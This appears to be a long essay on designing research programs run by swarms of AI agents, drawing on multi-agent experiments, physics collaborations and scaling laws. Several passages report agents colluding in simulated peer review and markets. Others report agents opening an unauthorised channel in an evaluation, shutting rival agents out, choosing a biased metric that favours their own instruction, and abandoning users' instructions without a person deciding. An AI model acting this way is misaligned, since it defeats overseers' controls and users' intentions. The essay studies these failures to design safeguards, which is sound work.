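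The experiment also included pairs of firms on different models, which divided the market about as much as pairs on the same model did. Shared weights are therefore not the cause, but the firms may still not have been reacting to each other, because each could have been making whichever product cost it least. Replacing one firm with a script that always makes 47 units of one product and 27 of the other would help test this. If the remaining firm still chose 80 and 5, it would not be adjusting to its rival.

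Despite these doubts, the comparison is a good reason not to rely on written bans. Asaria and colleagues cite it to support their principle that designers should build institutions rather than write instructions. In a research program, the software that assigns reviewers can prevent two agents from reviewing each other, which is safer than asking them not to trade favours.

### Colluding reviewers in a simulated conference

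Large conferences often let reviewers bid for the papers they would like to review. In July 2026 the AI conference AAAI reported signs that some reviewers were coordinating their bids to get one another's papers. In *CABAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated this with 140 reviewer agents, all running on the same model, and 100 invented papers that each received three reviews. They told about 18 agents in one version and 47 in another to form rings of two or three and bid for their partners' papers. Because these agents were told to collude, the results show what collusion can do but not how likely agents are to start it.

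When everyone bid honestly, 28 to 30% of the targeted papers had a ring member among their reviewers. Collusion raised this to between 72 and 77%. Ring members scored these papers about two points higher, on a ten-point scale, than honest reviewers of the same papers. With three reviews per paper, having a ring member as a reviewer raised a paper's average score by just under 0.9 points.

Collusion had much less effect on the conference as a whole. With honest reviewers, 23 of the 30 papers that an independent grader liked best were also in the top 30 by review score, and collusion barely changed that number. It mostly harmed decisions about particular papers, so people who monitor only a program's average review quality could easily miss the harm.

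Colluders were hard to identify from their bids, because honest reviewers with similar interests also bid for one another's papers. In the version with 18 colluders, one detection method found 16 of them but also flagged 73 honest reviewers. A stricter method flagged about four reviewers, about three of them colluders. If three in 18 colluders are detected, the penalty must be at least six times the gain to meet the deterrence condition. About one in four of the penalised reviewers would be innocent.

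Collusion in peer review should be easier to prevent among AI agents than among people. Conferences let reviewers bid on papers because people have different expertise, but copies of one model can all review the same papers about equally well. A program can therefore assign reviewers randomly with little loss in review quality. If each paper gets three reviewers drawn from 140, an agent's partner in collusion would review a given paper only about 2% of the time. AAAI responded to collusion among its reviewers by restricting assignments in which two people review each other's work. This stops direct swaps, but three reviewers can still trade favours if each reviews the next one's paper.

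### Coordination through shared storage

Agents may also influence one another through channels their designers did not recognise as channels. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) recounts how over a thousand agents that were supposed to work separately in an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 organised themselves around an aim nobody had set.

Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, tested a harmless version of this in which the channel was a place to save notes. Each run had four agents with short arithmetic tasks. Each agent's instructions described the storage as part of its own workspace and never mentioned other agents. Two of the four needed each other's results. In one run, one agent had to add up the digits of 861298 (34) and the other the digits of 659838 (39). Both had to report the product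 of the two sums, 1,326, but neither had the other's number.

A second researcher also replicated the experiment, rebuilding the software from a written protocol without seeing the original. When agents on GPT-6 Astra shared the storage, both agents in the pair got the right answer in 49 of 50 runs with the original software and 47 of 50 with the rebuilt version. When the researchers cut the channel by giving each agent private storage and changing nothing else, no pair succeeded with either version, so the agents' success depended on each other's notes.

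The GPT-6 Astra agents were not colluding, because the tasks called for the right answer. They may not even have been communicating deliberately. They saved their results in every run, whether or not anyone else could read them, so they seem to have been keeping notes for themselves.

Whether the information reached other agents depended on small details. The original instructions told agents to check their workspace again before submitting an answer. Without that phrase, the number of runs in which any GPT-6 Astra agent read another's entry fell from 50 to 1, because the agents checked the storage only once, while it was still empty. Agents on some other models rarely saved anything, so their partners had nothing to find. But when the researchers put the partner's result in the storage in advance, agents on all four models tested used it. A program therefore can't assume that a model that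 seems not to communicate will stay that way, since a routine change to its instructions could be enough to make it start.

Asaria and colleagues found a similar leak in their population. One agent looked at the list of jobs running on the shared computers, mistook another laboratory's experiment for its own earlier work, and cited the results. The other laboratory did nothing to cause this, so the two were not colluding. But if both had published the result, readers might have taken it for independent confirmation.

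### Agents with incompatible instructions

Agents can also fail by working against each other. In another experiment, Anthropic told three copies of one Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The copies had four hours and did not know about one another at first. Anthropic ran this 120 times for each model. It classed a run as a truce if all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict, as force if one agent shut the others out, and as passivity if all but one withdrew.

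Agents on Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs. Most runs on the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force or never settled, and some runs ended with agents withdrawing. Runs on Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

Newer models are better at ending such conflicts, but the problem remains. Anthropic notes that agents running on the Mythos models often shut the other agents out before making peace, and that more capable agents can take forceful action more quickly. Even at 98%, about 20 of every 1,000 conflicts would end some other way.

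A truce also doesn't mean that the agents did what their users wanted. In several Mythos 5 runs, they held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up their original instructions. One agent looked for a measure that would seem neutral to the others but favour its own language. The agents could fulfil at most one of the three instructions, but a person should arguably have chosen which one. In many of the successful runs, the agents did ask a person to step in.

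Anthropic suspects that agents reach a truce partly because they can predict how others will react. The same ability would presumably help them collude, so models that fight less could be better at fixing prices or trading reviews.

Agents can also get in each other's way without open conflict. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated everyday settings where several users shared a resource. In all four, groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests, and some teams stalled as they grew. When the agents shared a budget, appointing a leader and stating the priorities clearly helped. For group orders, blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than rerunning them did.

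A research program has an advantage over these groups of users because one organisation usually gives all the instructions. A single agent that read all three assignments in Anthropic's experiment would probably have noticed the contradiction before any work began. A program can run this check whenever it assigns tasks that affect the same files or equipment, and send any conflicting assignments to someone with the authority to choose between them.

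### Separate roles and logged channels

Separating roles removes some opportunities for collusion. In Asaria and colleagues' design, the agents that apply for compute never exchange messages with the three that judge the applications, and each judge scores alone. Törnberg also recommends recording each review before the reviewers see one another's, and choosing reviewers from different operators and model families. Mixing families may reduce shared errors, but it is a weaker defence against collusion, since the mixed pairs of firms divided their market as readily as the matched ones.

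Törnberg proposes that agent operators earn credits by reviewing papers and spend them on submitting their own, so that the supply of reviews keeps up with submissions. He warns that such credits could encourage superficial reviews and collusion, and suggests having others review the reviews. A program that uses credits should at least award the same number for a rejection as for an acceptance.

No program can close every public channel, because agents need the shared record to avoid repeating work, but it can hide from agents who reviewed which paper. This makes favours harder to return, but it conflicts with another of Törnberg's recommendations, that decisions and the reasons for them should be open to scrutiny and appeal. One compromise is to publish the reasons without the reviewers' names and give the full log to an auditor that neither writes nor reviews papers.

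Logs raise the chance of catching collusion and provide the evidence needed to test for it, but they don't prevent it. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend giving each agent its own storage unless there is a reason to share. Where agents share storage, each should have a labelled section, and the log should record who wrote every entry.

An auditor can easily mistake accidental name clashes in such a log for collusion. In one set of 50 runs with agents on GPT-5 nano, 17 appeared to show one agent using another's notes. In most of these, two agents had happened to choose the same name for their own notes, such as "temp", and one had overwritten the other's. When the researchers counted only entries whose names the agent reading them had not used itself, the number fell to 2.

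## What large scientific collaborations show

Physicists have long done research in very large groups. Some experiments involve thousands of people who share instruments, software and data and have to agree on one result. These groups face several of the same problems as a swarm of agents and have developed ways to deal with them.

### How a large experiment reaches one result

In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina compares physicists at large particle experiments with molecular biologists. Her article *How Superorganisms Change* describes experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. These experiments could involve well over a thousand physicists and last up to twenty years. She found no central office that collected information and issued orders. Institutes joined through informal agreements with no legal force.

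Constant reporting kept the work coordinated. At meeting after meeting, groups reported what they had done and every known difficulty with it. Many decisions then seemed obvious, and a formal decision often just approved what people had already settled. In 1989, for example, a physicist who worried that the ageing computer that recorded the data might not last asked the manufacturer how often such computers failed at each age, hoping to learn when to replace it. This works well when facts can settle a question. Otherwise, if nobody openly makes the decision, people who disagree have no clear moment to object.

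Physicists who speak at conferences represent their whole experiment and may not have done the work they present. Papers list everyone, and The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Large Hadron Collider/ATLAS at CERN* (2008) counts 2,926 authors from 169 institutions, in alphabetical order, on a paper describing ATLAS, one of CERN's detectors. AIP's *From Lone Genius to Wisdom of the Crowd* raises the question of how far all of them are accountable for a mistake by a few. In a 2006 survey at BaBar, an experiment in California, 58% of the 235 members who took part wanted to change the alphabetical list, according to Symmetry's *Credit where credit due*.

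Knorr Cetina reports in *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation* that physicists also spend more time understanding their own equipment than analysing data. They need to know how often the detector misses a particle and how often something else looks like one. One physicist told her that a systematic error is "just a way to measure our ignorance". In early 1991, there were about 45 rival sets of figures for how quarks and gluons are distributed inside the proton, and nobody knew which was right. The physicists preferred to run their calculation with all of them and count the spread of the answers as part of the uncertainty.

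Agents could do the same. If ten reasonable analyses of the warm-up experiments give improvements between 0.002 and 0.012, an agent can report that range instead of choosing one figure, although the range covers only the possibilities somebody has thought of.

In *How the first neutral-current experiments ended* (1983), the historian Peter Galison describes a case where physicists had nearly ruled out the right answer in advance. At the start of the 1970s, few physicists saw reason to expect "neutral currents", in which a neutrino hits a particle and remains a neutrino. They assumed that the neutrino would turn into a charged particle such as a muon. When photographs from one experiment showed collisions with no muon, the physicists at first suspected that the muon had escaped at a wide angle. They later recognised many such events as neutral currents.

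Different evidence convinced different members of the group using the Gargamelle detector. Franklin (1988), reviewing Galison's book *How Experiments End*, notes that some members, particularly the physicist Donald Perkins, attached great importance to a single photograph, while others did not. A group whose members rely on different evidence is less likely to accept a result because of one flawed piece of evidence.

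### Separate teams and separate detectors

Several teams in a collaboration may analyse the same data. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) advises collaborations to decide how they will present the combined result before they see the separate results. Otherwise they could choose the combination method that gives the answer they like.

CERN's Large Hadron Collider has two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, which differ in design. Separate collaborations run them and collect their own data. In July 2012 both collaborations announced a new particle, which proved to be the Higgs boson. ATLAS measured its mass as 126.0 GeV (a unit physicists use for particle masses) and CMS as 125.3 GeV. The two values agree within the stated errors.

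Matching results from two detectors can still be misleading. In late 2015 both detectors found slightly more pairs of photons than expected with a combined energy near 750 GeV. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers about a possible new particle, but the excess disappeared when more data arrived in 2016. Neither signal had been strong enough to count as a discovery, and physicists who search in many places should expect some chance coincidences. The two collaborations also use the same collider and much of the same theory to predict what known particles will do, so a problem with either could affect both results.

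### Blind analysis

An analyst has to decide which data to exclude, which corrections to make and when to stop looking for mistakes. It is tempting to stop once the answer looks right. Suppose an effect does not exist and an analyst tries ten ways of selecting the data, each with an independent 5% chance of giving a significant result. The chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The real figure would be lower, because selections from the same data overlap, but still well above 5%.

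In a blind analysis, physicists make these choices before they see the answer. A search for a rare particle decay might go like this:

1. The physicists work out where in the data the decay should appear, and hide that region.
2. They develop their selection rules on simulated events and on control samples, such as real events that fail one of the requirements for the signal.
3. They estimate how many ordinary events will look like the decay, and how uncertain that estimate is.
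4. Colleagues review the method and ask for changes.
5. The collaboration agrees to accept the result, whatever it is, and only then looks at the hidden region.

For a measurement, software can add a secret number to the answer and remove it at the end.

The fourth step matters because reviewers are also more critical of results they dislike. At BaBar, internal review often took place before anyone saw the result, according to *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) says that if reviewers find that analysts tuned their method to produce a larger signal, the collaboration has to discard the data those analysts used and analyse other data.

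Particle physicists first used blind analysis after one of them, Luis Alvarez, looked at a claimed discovery of free quarks. The result depended on several corrections and on decisions about which runs to accept. Alvarez suggested a blind analysis, and the group that had claimed the discovery published no further results on free quarks. Blind analysis has a rule against changing the analysis after seeing the result, but the rule has exceptions. If every dark matter candidate turned out to have arrived at midnight on the first Saturday of a month, physicists should investigate.

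Blind analysis takes longer, and *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) argues that it can severely hinder the search for systematic errors and hide unexpected events. BaBar discovered one particle in a non-blind analysis, although *Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* adds that such exploration has often led people astray. In *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics*, Chekanov (2021) argues that physicists apply blinding inconsistently. He also thinks the traditional form is unsuitable for searches where the data are far more precise than the predictions for known particles.

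A collaboration can get some of both benefits by exploring an early portion of the data openly, then leaving that portion out of the final result. It needs to decide the portion's size beforehand.

### A fake signal that tested the whole group

Blind analysis guards against bias, but it doesn't show whether a collaboration would recognise a real discovery. Physicists at LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, used fake signals to test whether they would. LIGO has detectors in Washington State and Louisiana that look for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space caused by events such as collisions of black holes. In 2010 nobody had detected one directly.

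A few members had permission to fake a signal in the detectors and keep a record of it in a sealed envelope. The other members knew this might happen, but not whether or when. Under LIGO's 2007 plan, for example, the number of fake signals was random, with an average of one and a 37% chance of none.

On 16 September 2010 a signal appeared in two gravitational-wave detectors. To estimate how often noise alone would do this, the physicists shifted one detector's data by more than the time a gravitational wave takes to travel between them, so any remaining matches had to be accidental. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott et al., 2011) reports that the first 100 shifts showed only that such a match would occur less than once in 23 years. The physicists then shifted four months of data by every multiple of five seconds, which gave the equivalent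 of about 200,000 years of observation.

This produced five accidental matches at least as strong as the candidate, a rate of one every 40,000 years. Because the search covered six categories of event, the physicists multiplied the rate by six, to about one every 7,000 years. This estimate was cautious because it treated the candidate as if it might be noise. All five matches paired the candidate's own signal in Washington with noise in Louisiana, and when the physicists left the candidate out, no match was as strong.

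The main team looked for the specific pattern that two merging objects would produce, while a second team looked for short bursts of any shape. According to Hayama (2011), the burst team estimated that noise would produce such an event about once in three years. Its threshold was once in eight years, so it claimed no detection. If both teams had been required to agree, the collaboration would have rejected the event. Instead, it had to judge which search was better suited to this kind of signal.

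Members of a physics collaboration voted unanimously that their evidence for a signal was good enough to announce, but the signal was fake. Before the vote, physicists had checked seismometers, magnetometers and other sensors for a local cause, an independent committee had reviewed the work, and the members had written a paper. They learned that the signal was fake when they opened an envelope on 14 March 2011, at a meeting with 300 people in the room and another 100 on video.

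The group passed, but the test had two faults. According to LIGO's account, the injection team had used old software with an outdated model of the signal and a sign error, which made the signal seem to come from the wrong part of the sky. The test could also have been harder. *Gravitational Waves* (2012) notes that the signal was strong enough to quickly convince nearly everyone that it was either real or a deliberate fake. In a talk published by LIGO (2017), a participant said the main benefit was that the collaboration had agreed for the first time on what evidence a discovery would need.

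Earlier tests had gone less smoothly. The sociologist Harry Collins watched the physicists argue for 18 months over the "Equinox Event", a fake signal from 2007. Collins (2011) says of the research for *Gravity's Ghost* that even at the end, nobody was sure whether they had succeeded or failed. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) describes a fake signal that an automatic quality filter removed from the main list because the ground in Louisiana was shaking when it arrived. The organisers revealed the details before anyone had searched the rejected events for candidates. When the group did search them, the fake stood out clearly, but its members could no longer investigate it blind.

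Fake signals can also remain in the data after the test ends. Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026), in *GW070605*, searched LIGO's old data with newer software and found what looked like two neutron stars merging in June 2007. Noise would produce such a strong signal only about once in a billion years. But the signal matched an undocumented fake in the channel that controls one of the detector's mirrors. The researchers had checked the known lists of fakes beforehand, and this one was not on them.

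### Errors that repetition did not catch

In September 2011 the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos sent 730 kilometres from CERN to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The analysis used some 15,000 neutrinos, so the random error was small. The physicists also blinded the analysis by using outdated values for the delays in their equipment, which hid the result until they had settled on their method.

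Critics suggested that the long pulses of neutrinos made the timing unreliable. CERN therefore sent much shorter pulses, and 20 neutrinos gave nearly the same result. But both measurements used the same timing equipment, including a badly connected optical fibre that made the neutrinos seem about 73 nanoseconds early. A clock running slightly fast partly offset this error.

OPERA's members found the faulty connection while checking their equipment. LVD, a neighbouring experiment at Gran Sasso, then helped to date the problem. Cosmic-ray particles sometimes pass through both detectors, and the difference between the two detectors' times had shifted by about 73 nanoseconds from 2008 to 2011. A third experiment, ICARUS, measured the CERN neutrinos without using the faulty connection and found that they travelled no faster than light. This was stronger evidence than OPERA's thousands of measurements,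 which all relied on that connection.

The failure of BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, involved an assumption about dust in our galaxy. In March 2014 its team announced a twisting pattern in the polarisation of the oldest light in the universe, and attributed it to gravitational waves from just after the Big Bang. Dust can produce the same pattern. The telescope observed at only one frequency and could not easily separate the two, so the team relied on models of the dust. Several of these assumed that about 5% of the dust's light was polarised. The strength of the dust pattern grows with the square of this percentage, so if the true figure is twice as high, the dust contributes four times as much.

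Data from the Planck satellite, which observed at several frequencies, later showed that dust could account for much or all of the signal. A joint analysis in 2015 found no clear evidence of the gravitational waves. The original team had measured the pattern correctly, and more observations at the same frequency would only have confirmed that measurement.

Such errors can last for decades. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) compared old published values with later, more accurate ones and found that the stated errors had often been too small. In 1941, for example, the physicist Raymond Birge recommended 299,776 kilometres per second for the speed of light, give or take 4. The modern value is about 16 kilometres per second higher, four times the stated error. The measurements Birge used agreed well with each other, which made the result look more certain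 than it was.

One possible cause is that physicists look harder for mistakes when a result differs from the accepted value. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* discusses the history of four other quantities. By a standard measure, the results fitted the published average of the time about twice as well as they fit today's value. However, the big corrections came with new techniques, so flaws shared by the old ones could explain the pattern without any bias.

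### What comparisons of many teams found

Few teams in physics analyse the same data, so it is hard to tell how much a result depends on the team that produced it. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles. Each team tested the same nine hypotheses, such as whether activity in a certain region rose with the size of a possible gain.

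No two teams used exactly the same method. On average, about 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority on each hypothesis. For five of the nine hypotheses, between 21% and 37% of the teams reported a significant effect. Yet many teams that reached opposite conclusions had similar maps of brain activity before they applied their final thresholds. Much of the disagreement therefore came from turning similar evidence into a yes or no. In a program that records only verdicts, nobody could see this or tell how much a single team's verdict depended on its choice of method.

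In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (2019), Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans tested whether agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from separate groups. They compared 51,292 published claims that a drug raises or lowers a gene's activity with a large set of automated experiments. A claim counted as replicated if the experiments showed a change in the same direction, which would happen about half the time by chance. Among claims with a consistent effect in the experiments, those resting on a single paper matched 19% more often than chance, and the best-supported claims, with about seven papers each, matched 45.5% more often than chance.

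The researchers then examined 2,493 claims that several papers supported. They called the community studying a claim centralised if a few authors had written many of the papers on it.

| Feature of the papers behind a claim | Odds ratio for replication |
|---|---|
| Few shared authors | 6.31 |
| Few shared methods | 6.30 |
| Few shared references | 5.53 |
| Centralised community | 0.36 |

Each ratio compares the highest value in the sample with the lowest. A ratio of 0.36 would reduce a 75% chance of replication to 52%. Widely supported claims from centralised communities replicated about as often as claims from a single paper. Papers that shared an author agreed 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for papers by separate teams.

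These findings are correlations, and centralised communities may form around claims that are harder to test. The automated experiments also contain errors. The features overlap, because people who work together tend to use the same methods. When Danchev and colleagues put all the features into one model, centralisation and the amount of support accounted for most of the associations seen with the other features. They also point out that repeated collaborations are more productive, so breaking them up could reduce output.

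Another well-known study concerns originality instead of accuracy. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They measured whether later work cites a paper without citing the earlier papers it built on:

$$D = \frac{n_i - n_j}{n_i + n_j + n_k}.$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, $n_j$ the number that cite both it and its references, and $n_k$ the number that cite only its references. A high score suggests the paper replaced earlier work. As team size increased from one to 50 members, papers fell by about 70 percentiles on this measure.

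Reference lists have become longer, and a later paper with a long list is more likely to cite the older work too, which lowers a paper's score on this measure for reasons unrelated to originality. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) adjusted for this and found that the effect of team size was very small, and became positive for teams of eight or more. The original result is therefore a weak reason to expect a large swarm to be unoriginal, and the crowding that researchers have observed directly among agents is better evidence.

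### How far the comparison holds for agents

Physicists in a collaboration have different teachers, specialities and opinions about what counts as good evidence. Copies of a model don't differ in these ways, so the photograph that persuaded Perkins would probably persuade all of them or none. People who work separately aren't fully independent either, since the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment made the same mistakes without talking to each other. But two separately named groups of copies are much less independent than ATLAS and CMS.

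An AI research program can reproduce the difference between the detectors more easily than the difference between the people. Two groups of agents can write their own training code, use separate evaluation data and measure the baseline themselves, so that a faulty script affects only one group. Both might still misread a null result, because that error comes from the model they share. For each important result, the research program could list everything that the original measurement and its check have in common. OPERA's list would have included the timing equipment, and BICEP2's list would have included the dust models.

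Concern for their careers and reputations also motivates scientists to catch errors. Several OPERA members declined to sign the first paper, and physicists on rival experiments had strong reasons to look for the mistake. Törnberg notes that agents can be copied or replaced, which weakens reputation as an incentive, and concludes that accountability has to rest with the people or organisations that run them. A research program can't rely on agents to challenge each other's results unprompted, so it has to assign that job. Having no career to protect may make an agent more likely to report a failure. But if its score depends on a positive result, it has much the same incentive as an ambitious physicist, and blinding is just as useful.

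Agents are easier to blind to a result than people are. A physicist who has seen a result can't forget it. When BaBar's members improved an analysis after seeing its result, they no longer called the new result blind. A program can give the data and the improved tools to a fresh agent that has never seen the result. Neither the notes that agent receives nor its training data must reveal the result. In the study by Shen and colleagues, one model was more likely to accept wrong code when it remembered the official fix.

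Blinding would also help an agent that measures the baseline as 3.20 when the record gives 3.25. Suppose the program secretly adds 0.37 to every loss the agent sees, so 3.20 appears as 3.57. The agent can't compare this with the record, so it has to judge its script by whether the code is correct. The program subtracts the 0.37 once the agent says it has finished. The added number would cancel out in a comparison between two recipes, so there the program can hide which one is new.

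Fake discoveries and planted errors are also easier to use with agents. LIGO's success in 2010 is limited evidence, because a group that recognised only half of such signals would still have a 50% chance of passing a single test. A program can copy a whole group of agents and its record many times, and plant a different error in each copy. If the agents catch the error in all 59 copies, they probably miss fewer than 5% of errors like these. The real record stays clean, which avoids the problem that Fong and colleagues ran into. If a program plants errors in the real record, it needs to keep a complete list of them and remove them before other agents build on them.

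Rerunning agents on the same question is less informative. It shows whether they are consistent, but *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* finds, in a mathematical model of science, that even repeated confirmation does not guarantee convergence on the truth. A program could easily have 70 copies of an agent analyse one dataset, as Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues did with 70 human teams. But the copies would probably choose similar methods, so their answers would differ less than the teams' did. The program would do better to assign different methods and report the spread of results. Similarly, thirty papers by copies that share code and notes resemble the work of a centralised community, and deserve less confidence than their number suggests.

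People are hard to keep apart. Knorr Cetina found physicists at CERN discussing their work over coffee, on the bus to town and while jogging through the nearby vineyards. Software can in principle isolate agents completely, but the agents in the OpenAI evaluation that Törnberg describes found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Whoever runs the agents should search their logs and shared systems for signs of contact before counting two groups as separate.

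## When adding agents speeds research

If a problem would take one agent three years, it seems a thousand agents should solve it in about a day. Standard economic models of automated research make a similar assumption. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that in these models each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are.

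A thousand agents make research much faster only if the work divides into parts that can be done at the same time, the parts fit together afterwards, the agents try different things, and someone can check the results as fast as the agents produce them. The agents need to try different things because a second copy of a discovery is worth almost nothing, whereas a second factory that copies the first can double output.

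### Steps that have to wait

Suppose a share $p$ of the work can go on in parallel and the rest has to happen in sequence. If one agent needs one unit of time for everything, $N$ agents need $(1-p) + p/N$, so the speedup is

$$S(N) = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N}.$$

Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to predict the benefit of adding processors, also applies to adding agents. If 5% of the work is strictly sequential, 1,000 agents give a speedup of $1/(0.05 + 0.00095)$, or 19.6. The speedup can't exceed 20 with any number of agents, because the sequential 5% takes as long as it did before. Nineteen agents give a speedup of 10, so adding the other 981 less than doubles it.

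| Strictly sequential share | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

Some research has to be done in sequence, for two reasons. Each step of a training run starts from the result of the previous step, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't make each run much shorter. Discoveries also build on each other. If a better training recipe requires 20 changes, each tested on top of the last, and each test takes a day, the research takes at least 20 days.

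Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, simulates how adding agents affects research speed by treating a task as a graph of steps, each of which can start only when the steps it depends on are finished. The longest chain of dependent steps limits the speedup. If a task has 1,000 equally long steps and its longest chain has 50, any number of agents can finish it at most 20 times faster than one agent could.

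*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) reports one small test in which nine agents worked on improving the training of a small language model. The time per experiment fell by a factor of 1.52 with two GPUs instead of one, and by a factor of 2.18 with four. By Amdahl's law, these figures imply that about 70% of the time shrinks as GPUs are added, which would cap the speedup at between 3.2 and 3.6. The remaining time is mostly the agents' own reasoning, so running the agents differently might raise the cap.

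Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of work is fixed. Gustafson's law describes the case where a program uses extra agents to do more work in the same time. If sequential work takes 5% of a run and 1,000 agents are busy for the rest, one agent would need $0.05 + 0.95 \times 1{,}000$, or about 950 times as long, to do the same work. The extra work has to be worth doing, however, and testing 950 warm-up lengths reveals little more than testing 20.

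### When a team does worse than one agent

Dividing sequential work can also lower its quality. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams on six benchmarks, giving both the same computing budget. On PlanCraft, a set of Minecraft crafting puzzles, a single agent succeeded 57% of the time. Teams succeeded 17% to 35% of the time, a relative drop of 39 to 70%.

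In the researchers' example, one agent can make a stone wall in three moves by looking up the recipe, putting the stone on the grid and crafting the wall. A team of agents split this work, with one handling the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Their messages to each other used up budget that they needed for reasoning.

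On a financial analysis benchmark, the same kind of team raised the success rate from 35% to 63%, because one agent could read company filings while others looked at regulation and operations. The average effect of teams across all six benchmarks was −0.3%, but this average is not very informative because the effect varied so much between benchmarks.

The nine models in the study were versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and Claude Sonnet from 3.7 to 4.5. Agents have improved a lot since then. In one of the Fermat runs, a lead agent running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 directed 999 others. A current model would probably do a three-move task without a team, so I don't read the 70% as a forecast for 2026.

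Steps still depend on one another, though, and Kim and colleagues found that the ranking of team types held on newer models.

Their findings also suggest that teams help less as models improve. Once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of a benchmark's tasks, adding agents tended not to help. The threshold is rough, since one kind of team gained slightly on a benchmark where single agents already succeeded 63% of the time. It also applies to a fixed set of tasks, and laboratories usually move on to harder ones as their models improve.

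### Fitting the parts together

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five agents that wrote a library of mathematical functions, analysed simulated data or produced an image file. Each job had 20 subtasks and came in three versions. In the first, 18 subtasks were independent; in the second, ten formed a chain; and in the third, 16 depended on one another. Amdahl's law predicts that five agents can be at most 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times as fast as one on these versions, respectively. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

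| | Subtasks assigned in advance | Agents choose subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Median speedup | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Median failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Median wait for the slowest agent | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

Teams that chose their own subtasks were typically slower than a single agent. Agents edited the same file at once, overwrote finished work, or started a subtask before the code it needed existed. They also sent more messages and spent more rounds without finishing anything. In teams with fixed assignments, no one could take over a slow agent's work, and the delay was longest when other subtasks depended on it.

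Both kinds of team used a lot of tokens. On the most sequential jobs, teams with fixed assignments used 5.8 times as many tokens on average for a speedup of 1.13 times.

The comparison overstates how well central planning works, because the researchers divided the work themselves and knew every dependency beforehand. A lead agent in a research program has to discover the dependencies, which takes time and tokens.

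Coordination costs can eventually make a larger team slower. Gunther's scalability law, which Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest testing next, adds a cost for every pair of agents that has to stay consistent:

$$S(N) = \frac{N}{1 + \alpha(N-1) + \beta N(N-1)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and no overhead per pair, this is Amdahl's law with 5% sequential work. With a tiny overhead per pair, $\beta = 0.0001$, the speedup peaks at about 14 with 97 agents. It falls to 6.6 with a thousand agents, slightly less than with ten. These values are invented, but they show why programs try to keep most pairs of agents from needing to coordinate.

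Anthropic saw a similar decline in its game-building swarms. As the number of agents rose from 10 to 80, the agents merged a smaller share of the proposed code changes. The share fell steeply for two older models and much less for newer ones.

### Looking in different places

Agents that search for software flaws don't have to combine much of their work, and one agent's miss doesn't spoil another's work. In Anthropic's comparison, a swarm of 45 agents searching 15 open-source projects found 266 flaws, while separate agents found 21. The swarm's agents reviewed each other's finds, and another agent decided which were new and valid.

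Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, and Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary. The separate agents found 21 flaws, including nine that the swarm missed. But the swarm also found more than half of those 21, so the separate agents added little to its findings.

Since the two methods did about equally well per token in the core code, the swarm's advantage was mostly that its agents could search where flaws were easiest to find. The agents also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and they were still finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate when the run ended. Anthropic didn't vary the number of agents, so the run doesn't show that 90 agents would have found flaws twice as fast. It did vary the model, and a swarm running on Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

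Mathematical research depends largely on a few good ideas. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes Claude's attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a then-unproved claim that certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on one line. Claude's first 650 ideas all failed. It then spent a day and a half directing about 60 subagents, which are agents that another agent starts and supervises. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it raised the proven minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

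| What the subagents did | Number |
|---|---|
| Developed the key ideas | 2 |
| Contributed ideas to those two | 13 |
| Looked for new ideas and found none | 30 |
| Checked the arguments | 13 |
| Helped write the paper | 2 |

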